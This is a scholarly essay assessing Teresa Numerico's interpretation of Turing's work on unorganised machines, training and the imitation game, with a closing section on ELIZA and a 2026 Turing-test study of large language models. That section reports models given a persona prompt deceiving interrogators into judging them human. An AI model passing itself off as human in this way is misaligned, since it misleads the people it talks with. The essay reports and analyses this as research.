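# Teresa Numerico's interpretation of Turing on machine intelligence and learning

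## Turing's texts and Numerico's writings about them

Teresa Numerico, an associate professor of logic and philosophy of science at Roma Tre University, has argued since 2005 that the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), a founder of computer science, did not think of intelligence as pure rule-following. On Numerico's reading, the machine that Turing expected to become intelligent starts out partly random, learns from a human teacher and makes mistakes as it learns. People then judge whether it is intelligent by conversing with it.

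According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* entry, however, Turing seems to have been convinced by the end of the war in 1945 that computable operations, the kind a rule-following machine can carry out, were enough to account for everything the brain does. Readers on both sides accept that Turing wanted to train machines, but they disagree about whether the trained machine is a new kind of machine or just another program for an ordinary computer. The evidence on this question is a handful of texts that Turing wrote between 1936 and 1951.

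### From the universal machine to the "heretical theory"

In "On Computable Numbers" (1936), Turing took up the German mathematician David Hilbert's question of whether there is a method that can decide, for any mathematical proposition, whether it is provable. To answer it, Turing had to define "method". He imagined a device with a paper tape, a head that reads, erases and prints symbols, and a finite table that fixes what the device does next in every situation. Some tables let a machine read the table of any other machine and do what that machine would do. A machine with such a table is called a universal machine. In today's terms, the universal machine is the computer, and the tables it reads are its programs.

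Turing showed that Hilbert's general method does not exist. Each table of instructions has a code number, so one can put all the machines in a list. Suppose some machine could pick out the ones that print an infinite decimal. Then one could build another machine that works out the first digit of the first such decimal, the second digit of the second, and so on, and prints a different digit each time. This new machine also prints an infinite decimal, so it belongs among the ones picked out, yet its output differs from all of theirs. Therefore no machine can pick them out, and Turing derived his answer to Hilbert from this result. In *The New Machine* (2010), Numerico is less interested in the proof than in its picture of the machine, in which the table alone determines what the machine is and nothing outside makes any difference.

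Three years later, Turing published "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals" (1939), which began as his doctoral thesis at Princeton. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that logical systems rich enough to include arithmetic leave some true formulae unprovable. Turing tried to get around this as far as possible by adding such a formula to the system as a new axiom. The resulting stronger system has an unprovable truth of its own, which he then added too, and so on. The attempt had no definitive outcome, but while making it Turing wrote that no formal logic could do entirely without intuition, by which he meant "spontaneous judgements which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning". Numerico dates the change in Turing's thinking about machines from this paper.

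The most important text for Numerico's interpretation is Turing's report *Intelligent Machinery* (1948). After his wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, Turing joined Britain's National Physical Laboratory to work on the design of an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). He wrote the report at the end of a sabbatical year in Cambridge. He started from the idea that human intelligence develops only with suitable education, and he looked for a comparable way to teach machines. In it he introduced unorganised machines, which are largely random at first and become organised through training, and he used the word "initiative" for what intelligence needs beyond obedience to instructions. The laboratory's director, Charles Darwin, criticised the report severely, and it did not appear in print until 1968.

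Numerico thinks Turing was franker in the report than in the famous paper that followed, because he could work from hunches in the report but had to justify every sentence in a paper for the philosophy journal *Mind*. This is plausible, but it means her interpretation relies more on a text Turing never published than on one he did.

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in *Mind* in 1950, is the source of what people now call the Turing test. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game. In its first form, a man (A) and a woman (B) answer questions from an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. They answer in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that C can't judge by their voices. A tries to mislead the interrogator and B tries to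 help, probably by telling the truth. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took A's place. Later in the paper, a man plays B, so that the contest is simply between a machine and a human being.

The interrogator can ask about almost anything but cannot ask for a practical demonstration. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes this as a machine passing for human by getting its arithmetic wrong. Numerico's thesis concerns a different kind of mistake, which a learner makes because it is trying something new.

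Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He measured capacity by the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in (in modern terms, in bits), and gave a figure of about 165,000 for the computer then running at Manchester. His prediction therefore assumed a machine with roughly 6,000 times as much storage.

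In a footnote to Numerico (2023), *Sulla necessità dell'apprendimento per l'Intelligenza artificiale*, the test has a jury of people without technical expertise, and the machine passes if it deceives them in a certain percentage of cases. Turing's 1950 rules have a single interrogator and set no percentage for passing, so his figure of 70 per cent is not a pass mark. The standard is how often the interrogator goes wrong when a man plays A. For the inexpert judges, Numerico (2024), in *Per una genealogia critica dell'intelligenza artificiale*, refers to the 1948 report and to a BBC discussion that Turing took part in on 10 January 1952. Numerico's version of the test thus combines several of Turing's texts.

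Turing ended the 1950 paper by proposing how to build a machine that could do well in the game. One would build a simple "child machine" and educate it, rather than program an adult mind directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that Turing wanted people to try both programming and the training of networks, which later writers often saw as rivals.

Turing returned to education in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (separate from his BBC radio talk that year, "Can Digital Computers Think?"). He again proposed starting with a simple machine and letting a suitable range of "experience" turn it into a more elaborate one, able to cope with far more situations. He added that no mathematical formula could settle what counts as a reasonable education. He also warned against choosing experiences that would automatically build the machine into a form decided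 in advance, which he thought almost as bad as hiding a man inside it.

### The later vocabulary

Numerico places Turing among several research traditions, some of which took shape only after his main texts. One is cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener launched with a book in 1948. Its central idea is feedback, in which an animal or machine uses the results of its earlier actions to adjust what it does next.

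Classical AI is the tradition, beginning in the 1950s, that treated intelligence as rule-based manipulation of symbols, with the premises and rules of inference set before the machine starts work. The name "artificial intelligence" dates from shortly before that tradition became dominant. It comes from a funding proposal that the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote in 1955 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Numerico notes that the proposal also included neural networks and machines that teach themselves.

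In machine learning, a program gets better at a task through experience, without the programmer spelling the task out completely. Numerico's 2023 chapter relies on a definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in which a program learns if its performance at a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with experience E. For a program that plays draughts, T is playing the game, P the share of games won and E the games already played. The definition applies only when all three are present, and outside games it is often unclear what P should be.

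A training set is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning system derives its behaviour. In supervised learning, people label the examples first. In unsupervised learning, the system groups the examples itself, though Numerico adds that the algorithm still determines what counts as a similarity.

### Numerico's works on Turing

The first is a book, Numerico's *Alan Turing e l'intelligenza delle macchine* (2005), an intellectual biography centred on Turing's idea of a machine. The university's repository has an abstract but not the full text. According to the abstract, Numerico follows that idea from the early logic through the wartime codebreaking to machine intelligence, and in the last two chapters tries to explain why cyberneticists and AI researchers both claimed Turing as a master although his position fitted neither group. Randomness and teaching do not appear in the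 abstract, so one can safely date only one part of the thesis to 2005, the claim that Turing stood apart from both groups.

In the same year Numerico contributed a chapter, "From Turing Machine to Electronic Brain", to *Alan Turing's Automatic Computing Engine*, a volume that the philosopher Jack Copeland edited for Oxford University Press. Numerico later cites the chapter for a fuller discussion of whether one can prove that a practical computer is equivalent to the theoretical machine of 1936.

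The fullest account in English is *The New Machine*, a 2010 article in a special issue of the *Rutherford Journal* on the history of computing, openly available online. The logician Robin Gandy had written of a "confluence of ideas in 1936", when Turing and Alonzo Church independently arrived at definitions of computability. Numerico argues for a second confluence around 1948, the year of Turing's report, Wiener's *Cybernetics* and a lecture on automata by the mathematician John von Neumann. Turing wanted a machine that could do what people regard as intelligent work, Wiener wanted machines that communicate with each other and with human beings, and von Neumann wanted an automaton that could build another at least as complex as itself. But in Numerico's account, all three were convinced that traditional formal logic was not enough to design such machines, and all were interested in disorder,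 error and organisation. Numerico even calls this a second revolution in computing, more important than the first computer project of 1945.

In 2010 Numerico thought it likely that the three men's ideas were simply "in the air" rather than the result of mutual influence, even though the men had some contact. *Language and communication in Turing's machine intelligence* (Numerico 2016) goes further and sets out to show that contacts with cybernetics shaped Turing's postwar views, as they did von Neumann's. The article is in Italian despite its English title, and appeared in the philosophy journal *Paradigmi*, in an issue dated 3/2015. The publisher sells the full text and only the abstract is free, so the evidence for this stronger claim is less open to inspection than the 2010 argument. In the abstract, Numerico also proposes a reading of the Turing test in which people attribute intelligence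 to a machine through their interaction with it.

Numerico's *The imitation game: Wittgenstein's influence on Turing's Test* discusses another possible influence. Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian-born philosopher, met Turing in Cambridge and disagreed with him about the foundations of mathematics. Numerico holds that Turing nonetheless adopted part of Wittgenstein's approach to language, which treats it as a tool people use in a social setting rather than a way of representing the world. Numerico sees this as a reason to think that Turing rejected a wholly algorithmic view of intelligence. Here too, only an abstract is available. In January 2026 the university's repository still listed the paper as in press for volume 5 of the *Rutherford Journal*.

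From 2021 on, Numerico writes more about present-day AI, using Turing as a point of comparison. In 2021 Numerico published an article on digital memory and a book, *Big Data e algoritmi*, and later adapted parts of the book for the 2024 genealogy of AI. The 2023 chapter on learning appears in *Educazione e intelligenza artificiale*, edited by Francesco Agrusti, and is free to read in full. In it Numerico uses passages from Turing, Wiener and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum to argue that learning was central to machine intelligence from the beginning. Much of the chapter is probably older than its date, because Numerico lists the 2021 book as forthcoming and says one web source was last checked in August 2019. But the chapter also mentions ChatGPT, so some of the text must have been added later.

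Numerico gave a talk on memory at the Festivaletteratura in Mantua on 7 September 2024. The newspaper *il manifesto* printed a version that morning, *Prove di memoria artificiale*, which is also available in full. In it, Numerico says that Turing hoped to simulate intelligence with a memory large enough to hold both information and the instructions for interpreting it. Since the machine stores both in the same digital code, higher-level instructions can alter lower-level ones as if they were data, which imitates how a person matures through education. This account is closer to the stored-program computer, a side of Turing's work that the 2010 article plays down, than to the random networks of 1948.

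## From the logical machine to the trained machine

In *The New Machine*, Numerico traces Turing's thinking from his logic of the late 1930s to his 1948 report on machine intelligence. The account begins with Turing's view that mathematicians cannot work by rules alone and ends with a machine that needs a trainer because its own rules are incomplete. Numerico concludes that Turing did not accept a computational model of intelligence. This claim is much stronger than the steps leading up to it and needs separate evidence.

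### Intuition and the choice of machine

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing divided mathematical reasoning, "rather schematically", into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition supplies spontaneous judgements, which are often right but can be wrong. For example, someone may simply see that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, and later find a detailed argument for it. The argument also relies on intuition, but in steps that are harder to doubt. Ingenuity is the skill of arranging propositions, and perhaps drawings, so that the intuitive steps are hard to doubt.

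In a formal logic, people use intuition mainly to accept the rules of inference as valid, and ingenuity to pick the useful steps from the many that the rules allow. Before Gödel, some people hoped that a finite set of rules would make intuition unnecessary. Turing thought that one could instead do without ingenuity, at least in theory. One can list everything the rules prove and search the list for the theorem one wants, so that "ingenuity is replaced by patience".

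Numerico's quotations from these pages match Turing's text apart from a word or two. But the article describes mechanical steps as those that need neither intuition nor ingenuity, while Turing contrasted them only with intuitive ones. With unlimited time, a machine can do without ingenuity, so intuition is the only thing a fixed set of rules cannot replace.

Turing developed the idea in two letters to Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician whose lectures had introduced him to Hilbert's problem. Numerico dates one to 21 April 1940. The year is an inference, since the Turing Archive lists a letter of 21 April with Robin Gandy's note "Must be 1940".

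Turing told Newman that mathematicians hit on a proof and then check it, and that they need many methods of checking because no system covers every possible proof. Newman seemed to have a single proof-checking machine in mind. Turing replied that with only one machine, people would have to accept that they could never solve some problems. He preferred to imagine many machines, each allowing a different set of proofs. By choosing a suitable machine, a mathematician can bring what is provable closer to what is true, and this choice takes intuition.

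*The Mathematical Objection* (Copeland, 2008) quotes the same passage with a clause that Numerico leaves out. In it, Turing says that one can in a sense approximate truth this way "as well as you please". So the series of machines may have no limit, even though each machine in it does.

Numerico then treats these machines as possible programs for an intelligent machine, which could choose among them itself if it learned from experience. This step connects the article's discussion of logic to the 1948 report, but it is Numerico's own, since in the letters the mathematician chooses the machine. Copeland takes a different idea from the letters, a "multi-machine picture" in which each stage of a person's mind is equivalent to some Turing machine, and different stages to different machines. On this view, intuition has a lasting place in mathematics even though the mind is equivalent to a rule-following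 machine at every stage.

The 1939 starting date is also less firm than Numerico suggests, because the idea that mathematicians go beyond any fixed method already appears in Turing's 1936 paper "On Computable Numbers". Turing considered the sequence of 0s and 1s that records which machines print an infinite decimal. No machine can print the whole sequence, but Turing thought that, as far as anyone knew, people could work out as many of its digits as they liked, provided they found "an essentially new method" whenever the old ones ran out.

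### Machines that begin without a design

The universal machine has a complete table from the start. In 1948 Turing asked what happens if someone instead puts a machine together "in a comparatively unsystematic way" from standard components. Numerico points out that Turing had also changed his model, from a person doing a calculation for the 1936 machine to an infant's brain for the unorganised machine. Turing believed that large parts of the cortex have no settled function at birth and that childhood training gives them one.

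For Numerico, the most important difference concerns universality. An unorganised machine has to become universal, and can do so only through outside interference, in this case from a trainer. Turing supports this reading when he calls converting a brain or machine into a universal machine "the extremest form of discipline" (quoted in Turrini 2025, *Abitare l'incomputabile*).

The P-type machine is a simple case of such training. It is a Turing machine without a tape, and most of its table is blank. When it reaches a situation that the table does not cover, it picks an action at random, enters it tentatively in the table and carries it out. If the trainer then sends a pain signal, the machine cancels the entry and must choose again when the situation recurs. If the trainer sends a pleasure signal, the entry becomes permanent.

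Suppose a machine has three gaps in its table and two possible actions for each, only one of which is right (the numbers are not Turing's). If the trainer responds to every choice separately, the machine has an even chance of being right each time, so it needs two tries per gap on average, or 6 in all. If the trainer instead gives pleasure only when all three choices are right, any other run ends in pain, which wipes out all three. The chance of success on any run is then ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛, so the training takes 8 full runs on average, or 24 choices. With ten gaps, the averages are 20 tries under the first policy and 1,024 full runs under the second.

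A trainer who responds to every choice must already know the right entry for each gap in the machine's table, which is close to writing the table by hand. A trainer who knows only what the finished behaviour should look like may have to wait a very long time for the machine to reach it. The machine guesses equally well with either trainer. Random choice gives it entries to try, but the information about which ones to keep comes from outside, so Numerico is right to make the trainer central.

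Turing began working such machines out by hand, but found it "altogether too laborious". Rouly's *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* describes building them in software and hardware about half a century later. In a simulation from 2000, P-type machines controlled 255 virtual mice that had to find food in an enclosure by smell. Most of the mice failed to learn how to survive. Three learned to stay near the food, and did so well that Rouly had to stop them at about 20,000 movements, while the group's average was 2,870. All 255 mice in a control group, which could smell the food but not learn, failed to survive.

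Rouly had added built-in drives and a library of ready-made behaviours, so the simulated machine differed somewhat from the one Turing described in 1948. Still, the simulation shows that a P-type machine can run as a program on a digital computer and can sometimes learn without a human teacher. The program itself counted a reduction in hunger as pleasure.

### What discipline leaves out

Turing thought that even a machine trained to be universal would lack initiative. He defined initiative only as the "residue" that discipline leaves out, and said that the task was to find out what it is in human beings and try to copy it in machines. Numerico concedes that Turing did not make clear how to do this. Turing's definition also leaves open whether a computer could produce initiative by following rules.

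Numerico emphasises one method from the report, in which the trainer starts with an unorganised machine and tries to give it discipline and initiative together. She infers from this method that the features of a universal machine are not sufficient for intelligence. But Turing also described starting with a universal computer, which already has discipline, and grafting initiative onto it by gradually letting it make more decisions. He thought that people should try both methods. Numerico's inference therefore holds for a universal machine that has only discipline, but it does not show that a suitably programmed or trained computer could never be intelligent.

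### The second confluence

The three men in Numerico's second "confluence of ideas" compare roughly as follows.

| | Turing | Von Neumann | Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | A machine that does intelligent work | An automaton that builds others at least as complex as itself | Machines that communicate with people and with each other |
| **View of logic** | No single formal system is enough, and choosing among systems takes intuition | Too rigid, because it ignores time and faulty parts | An open process, with no closed set of postulates |
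| **Mistakes** | A learner has to risk them | Faults are bound to happen, and the automaton should keep working | Feedback lets a machine adjust to the results of its actions |

In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann made the most technical complaint about formal logic, that it deals in "rigid, all-or-none concepts" and ignores the length of a chain of reasoning. Length matters in a real machine because each operation takes time and has a small chance of going wrong. If one operation in a thousand fails, a chain of a thousand operations will run without a fault only about 37 per cent of the time. Von Neumann observed that living things keep the effects of a fault small and keep working, while engineers make its effects as large as possible so that they can find and remove it. He wanted a logic for machines that could also keep working despite faults.

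Numerico says that Turing, by contrast, regarded mistakes as useful for producing intelligence. The best-known evidence is a 1947 lecture, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He argued that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, so it is unfair to demand that a machine never give a wrong answer. That argument makes the risk of error a condition of intelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying that errors help to produce it. Numerico's description fits the P-type machine better, because a wrong choice there at least prompts a correction.

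The three men disagreed about what to build. Von Neumann believed that automata above a certain level of complexity could maintain or even increase that complexity by themselves, so his project has no trainer, a figure Numerico considers crucial in Turing's. In a letter to Wiener in late 1946, he also argued that they should start with much simpler organisms because the human nervous system was too complex. Wiener was more confident that machines built around feedback could reproduce some of what a nervous system does.

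Some of Numerico's evidence also dates from after 1948. Wiener's clearest statement about logic comes from a 1956 memoir, and Turing told the biologist J.Z. Young in 1951 that his mathematical work on how organisms take shape might help to show what kinds of brain structure are possible. The "confluence" is convincing as a shared complaint about formal logic and a shared interest in biology, but much less so as a common plan for a new machine.

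### Whether Turing thought the brain computable

According to Numerico, many interpreters are wrong to think that Turing accepted "the computational model of intelligence". Numerico starts from Turing's distinction between continuous machines, whose states shade into one another, and discrete machines such as computers, which jump from one state to the next. Turing counted the brain as continuous. Following an article by Giuseppe Longo, Numerico infers that a computer could only imitate the brain's behaviour, not work like it. The computer could fool a jury, but this would be "cheating". Actually reproducing human intelligence might require another type of machine, and Numerico sees the unorganised machines as Turing's first attempts to design one.

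Numerico quotes Turing's remark that discreteness serves no evolutionary purpose, so nature could not be expected to produce "truly 'discrete' brains". In the sentence before it in the 1948 report, however, Turing wrote that brains very nearly are discrete machines, and that they could have been made fully discrete without any change in their essential properties. If so, their continuity has little to do with their intelligence.

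In 1950 Turing returned to the point and granted that the nervous system is not a discrete machine, but replied that an interrogator in the imitation game could not take advantage of the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this as an assertion that a program can approximate the brain as closely as one likes. Turing's claim is more modest, because it concerns what an interrogator could detect. To that extent, Numerico is right that imitating the brain's behaviour does not require copying its mechanism. But Turing did not say that the imitation would fall short of intelligence.

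The most damaging evidence comes from the 1948 report. Andrew Hodges, who wrote Turing's biography and the Stanford entry, quotes a passage about what Turing called a universal practical computing machine, meaning a digital computer. Turing wrote that it should be easy to model any particular machine inside such a computer "instead of having to work with a paper machine as at present". With "quite definite 'teaching policies'", the programmer could add those too, let the whole system run, and then break in like an "inspector of schools" to check its progress. So Turing expected to run the pupil as a program, and the teacher too if its policies were definite enough. Hodges adds that Turing's examples of random elements used the digits of π, which a computer can calculate, so randomness need not take these machines beyond computation either.

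The same passage counts against another of Numerico's suggestions, that Turing doubted whether anyone could build a practical universal machine. Numerico cites Turing's remark that no proof of the required kind would give "any intellectual satisfaction", but there he was doubting a proof of equivalence with the theoretical machine. In the 1947 lecture, as Turrini quotes it, Turing said that machines such as the ACE could count as practical versions of the machine he had described in 1936.

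In *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, Hodges (2002) says that Turing's "whole thrust after the war" was towards showing that the action of the brain must be computable. Hodges knows of only one sentence in Turing's work that points to a physical process beyond Turing machines. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said that a computer could imitate the brain only if the brain's behaviour was in principle predictable by calculation, and mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's view that quantum mechanics rules this out. This is a real reservation, but it concerns physics and gives no reason to think that training a machine would get round the problem.

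Hodges also suggests how Turing came to this view. He thinks Turing was open in 1939 to the idea that intuition goes beyond what machines can do, and guesses that he dropped it around 1941, after seeing what mechanical methods could achieve against the German naval Enigma cipher. Numerico's account is nearly the reverse, with Turing starting to move away from the logical machine in 1939. Copeland rejects Hodges's story, saying that no text supports it and that Turing's early papers are consistent with his later views. He also asked Peter Hilton, a wartime colleague and friend of Turing's, who replied that if Turing's thinking was changing so dramatically, "he concealed the fact very effectively". Copeland's argument also counts against Numerico's turning point, but the rest of her interpretation could still hold, because the sequence of a mind's stages may not be computable even if each stage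 is equivalent to some Turing machine. Copeland leaves that question unanswered.

Other writers support the negative half of Numerico's claim. Turrini argues that Turing's 1936 thesis covers only the operations that people use in computing a number, and that he never said a Turing machine could carry out every operation of the human mind. *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* likewise rejects the assumption that Turing was trying in 1936 to establish that mental procedures do not go beyond mechanical ones. Both are right about 1936. For the postwar period, even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Turing presented the computability of mental action more as a hypothesis than as a conclusion he had argued for in detail. But he stated that hypothesis with growing confidence, which is evidence that he believed it.

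Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot offered a less radical reading in 1996. They saw the unorganised machines as an anticipation of connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple, neuron-like units that change through training. Numerico mentions this reading but prefers to call the unorganised machines new machines, only loosely comparable to the earlier ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Turrini quotes, also finds it remarkable "how different this abstraction was" from the machine of 1936, though he notes that Turing connected the two. The connectionist reading explains the difference without implying that a computer could not simulate the networks.

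Numerico's claim holds if a "computational model" means that a programmer writes out all the rules of intelligent behaviour in advance. Turing did not think this was the only way to make an intelligent machine, and he took seriously the idea of developing one from a partly random network. The claim does not hold if it means that intelligence needs something no digital computer can do, because Turing planned to run his unorganised machines on a digital computer.

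## Teaching, language and the imitation game

Under Turing's plan to run unorganised machines as programs on a computer, people would still have to teach the program and judge whether it had become intelligent. In 1950 he connected these two tasks in a practical way, by proposing the child machine as a route to a machine that would do well in the imitation game. Numerico sees a deeper connection, because on her account exchange with people is both how a machine becomes intelligent and how people recognise its intelligence.

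### Interference and the teacher

Numerico sets out the teaching half of this account in her 2023 chapter in Agrusti's volume, starting from a comparison in Turing's 1948 report. Turing thought it unfair to compare a machine fresh from the factory with a university graduate. Contact with other people since birth has changed the graduate's behaviour and given him a stock of standard routines, which he can vary or apply in new situations. So if a man is a machine, Turing wrote, he is one "subject to very much interference". He often communicates with others and constantly takes in sights and other stimuli.

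A fair comparison would therefore need a machine that has had an upbringing. Numerico thinks this makes a teacher essential, and that the teacher should be an expert in teaching rather than electronics. She thinks only interaction with a teacher can give a machine initiative. Without it, the machine would keep repeating its programmer's instructions and never surprise anyone. Numerico describes the educated machine as a hybrid, because its behaviour comes partly from the teacher's skill and partly from its own ability to use the lessons.

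She then goes further than Turing by taking interference to mean that knowledge is "situated", or dependent on the circumstances in which people acquire it, and that communities produce it together. In her view, individuals can be original only by building on routines they share with others. Turing's graduate supports part of this, since his routines come from contact with people. But Turing also counted visual stimuli as interference, and people receive those even when walking alone in the hills.

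Turing also used "interference" for work on machinery. He wrote that "appropriate interference, mimicking education" could train a network of simple two-state units to do any job, given enough time and units. According to the abstract of *Intelligent Machinery*, the training in one of his examples continues until the machine's organisation resembles that of the ACE computer. Interference can therefore produce a machine that follows instructions as well as one that thinks originally. Turing meant any kind of outside influence, and Numerico added the social theory of knowledge.

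### Language as communication

Because a teacher and a pupil need some means of exchange, Numerico argues that the education Turing had in mind is possible only if language is a means of communication. Classical AI, by contrast, used language to represent knowledge. A classical program might store the sentence "the kettle is hot" and a rule that hot things burn, then derive a warning from them. A teacher would say the same sentence to stop a child from reaching for the kettle.

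The contrast is useful, but Numerico's "only" is too strong. The sentence works as a warning because it also represents the kettle as hot, so a teacher needs language for both purposes.

The passages she quotes from Turing don't describe a machine learning through conversation either. The trainer of a P-type machine sends it only pleasure and pain signals. In 1948 Turing also listed things a machine might learn, including chess, poker, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, as "the most human of these activities". But he doubted it was feasible, because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and the ability to move about. Turing treats language there as a hard subject for the machine to study, not as the medium through which it learns everything else.

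Two years later, Turing made written conversation the test, and the reasons he gave were practical. He wrote that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. They also left out the body, and he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to "shine in beauty competitions". These reasons do not yet amount to a claim that intelligence is social.

One of Turing's sample answers fits Numerico's interpretation better. When asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the player declines and says that it never could write poetry. The answer shows no poetic ability, but many people would say the same, and it succeeds purely as a conversational reply.

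### Social attribution and deception

Numerico interprets the test itself in the 2016 article in *Paradigmi*, of which only the abstract is openly available. There Numerico says that the test illustrates "the centrality of interaction for the social attribution of intelligence to machines". The abstract leaves two readings open. On the first, people find out whether a machine is intelligent by talking to it, much as they do with each other, and they are sometimes wrong. On the second, being intelligent is just being treated as intelligent by others, so a community's settled judgement could not be wrong.

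The weaker version is close to Turing's text, and the stronger one gets some support from his expectations about the future. In an article for the Italian newspaper l'Unità on 22 June 2012, Numerico reports that Turing expected machines to pass the test within fifty or a hundred years. He also expected the idea of intelligence to change enough by then to include some mechanical activities. If so, society helps determine what the word "intelligent" means. But people who agree on a word's meaning can still apply it to the wrong things, so this does not establish the stronger version.

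In the same article, Numerico writes that Turing's wish to find machines a place in human society reminds her of his own sense of being different, emotionally, cognitively and sexually. She imagines him wondering whether "normal" people might accept him as one of them if he worked at dialogue. This is speculation, and she cites no letter or remark of Turing's to support it. His prosecution for homosexuality came in 1952, too late to have influenced the test, although the law was older.

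The social reading is hard to reconcile with Numerico's 2010 view that a computer that passes the test is only "cheating". That view implies that the jury has made a mistake, but on the stronger version of social attribution there is nothing for the jury to be mistaken about. Numerico repeats the idea of a deceived jury in the 2023 chapter.

One can reconcile the two readings by separating the interrogator's belief about the player's identity from the belief about its intelligence. An interrogator who is deceived into taking a machine for a human being is wrong about what it is, but may be right that it is intelligent, because its skill in conversation is real evidence of intelligence. To accept this solution, Numerico would have to give up the idea that passing is only cheating and settle for the weaker version of social attribution.

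### Wittgenstein's possible influence

Numerico argues, in the paper available only as an abstract, that Turing adopted Wittgenstein's view of language as a social tool. If he did, the social reading of the test would have a source in Wittgenstein. Turing could have picked up the idea at their meetings in Cambridge, but it is harder to establish that he did.

The best evidence that Wittgenstein influenced the imitation game would be a letter or draft in which Turing connected the two, or a report from someone who heard him do so. It would also help if Turing's writing about language had moved towards something distinctive of Wittgenstein soon after their discussions. A general resemblance is weak evidence, especially because Numerico's work suggests another possible source.

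Numerico explained in 2010 that Wiener regarded control as a kind of communication, since controlling someone's actions means sending them a message in the imperative. This view also treats language as something people use to get things done. Turing had some contact with cybernetics through the Ratio Club, a British discussion group on the subject that he occasionally attended. In the *Paradigmi* article, Numerico stresses his interest in cybernetics but lists nothing by Wittgenstein in the references. To make the case for Wittgenstein, she would need to find something in the imitation game that cybernetics does not explain equally well.

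Turing opened his 1950 paper by declining to define "machine" and "think". He worried that people use these words differently, and that relying on their usage would turn the question into something like a Gallup poll, so he set ordinary usage aside and invented a game with its own rules. *The Feasibility of Turing's Child-Machine* (González Fernández, 2025) describes his decision not to define the words as a move away from definitions and towards the uses of concepts. That sounds like Wittgenstein, but Wittgenstein usually advised looking at how people actually use a word, which Turing chose not to do here.

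Numerico infers that Turing rejected a wholly algorithmic view of intelligence, but this would not follow even if the influence were real. A program that runs entirely by rules can still use language as a social tool, and some now do so very well.

### ELIZA and the language models

ELIZA was an early warning of how easily people credit a simple program with intelligence. Weizenbaum wrote it in the 1960s and named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* whom a professor trains to speak like a lady. It played a psychotherapist, using simple rules to produce questions a therapist might ask. In the 2023 chapter, Numerico says that Weizenbaum meant it as an amusement, but that many people, some highly educated, were willing to regard it as intelligent. Their reaction made him a critic of AI.

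ELIZA is awkward for Numerico's account because nobody taught it through experience and it did not learn from its conversations. One half of her account can therefore hold without the other, since people can attribute intelligence to a machine that never went through the process that is supposed to produce it.

Numerico also adopts Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing. A machine can decide, but choosing involves human judgement and accepting responsibility. For example, a program might decide which job applicants get an interview, but the employer has to answer for the result. This limits what social attribution can achieve, because people may come to treat a machine as intelligent and still be unable to hold it responsible.

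According to Numerico, ELIZA could pass a restricted version of the Turing test. It does badly in the standard version, where the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the standard version with ELIZA and several large language models, programs that learn to produce text from statistical patterns in vast amounts of writing.

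They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then had to say which was the person. Every participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. Two of the models played some games with minimal instructions and others with a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, and later ran another 396 fifteen-minute games. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

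| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | not tested |

The models with a persona passed because interrogators picked them as the human at least as often as random guessing would, which is half the time. GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it played against. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not just guessing.

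Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met Turing's prediction that interrogators would make the right identification no more than 70 per cent of the time. Interrogators were right in 64 per cent of games with GPT-4.5 and 62 per cent with LLaMa, although the undergraduates among them were right slightly more than 70 per cent of the time.

Even if intelligence is a matter of social attribution, the interrogators' verdicts do not establish that these models are intelligent, because the interrogators had to say which witness was human, not which was intelligent. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12 per cent. In explaining their verdicts, they mentioned style and the flow of the conversation far more often than knowledge. Some chose a witness as the human because it had made a mistake or did not know something, so for them a display of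 intelligence could count against a witness.

The effect of the persona prompt supports the same point. It raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent, but instructions about slang and shyness can hardly have doubled the model's intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a press release about the study, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and Jones calls it "a game about lying" for the models. Their results therefore fit Numerico's 2010 description of a deceived jury better than the stronger version of social attribution.

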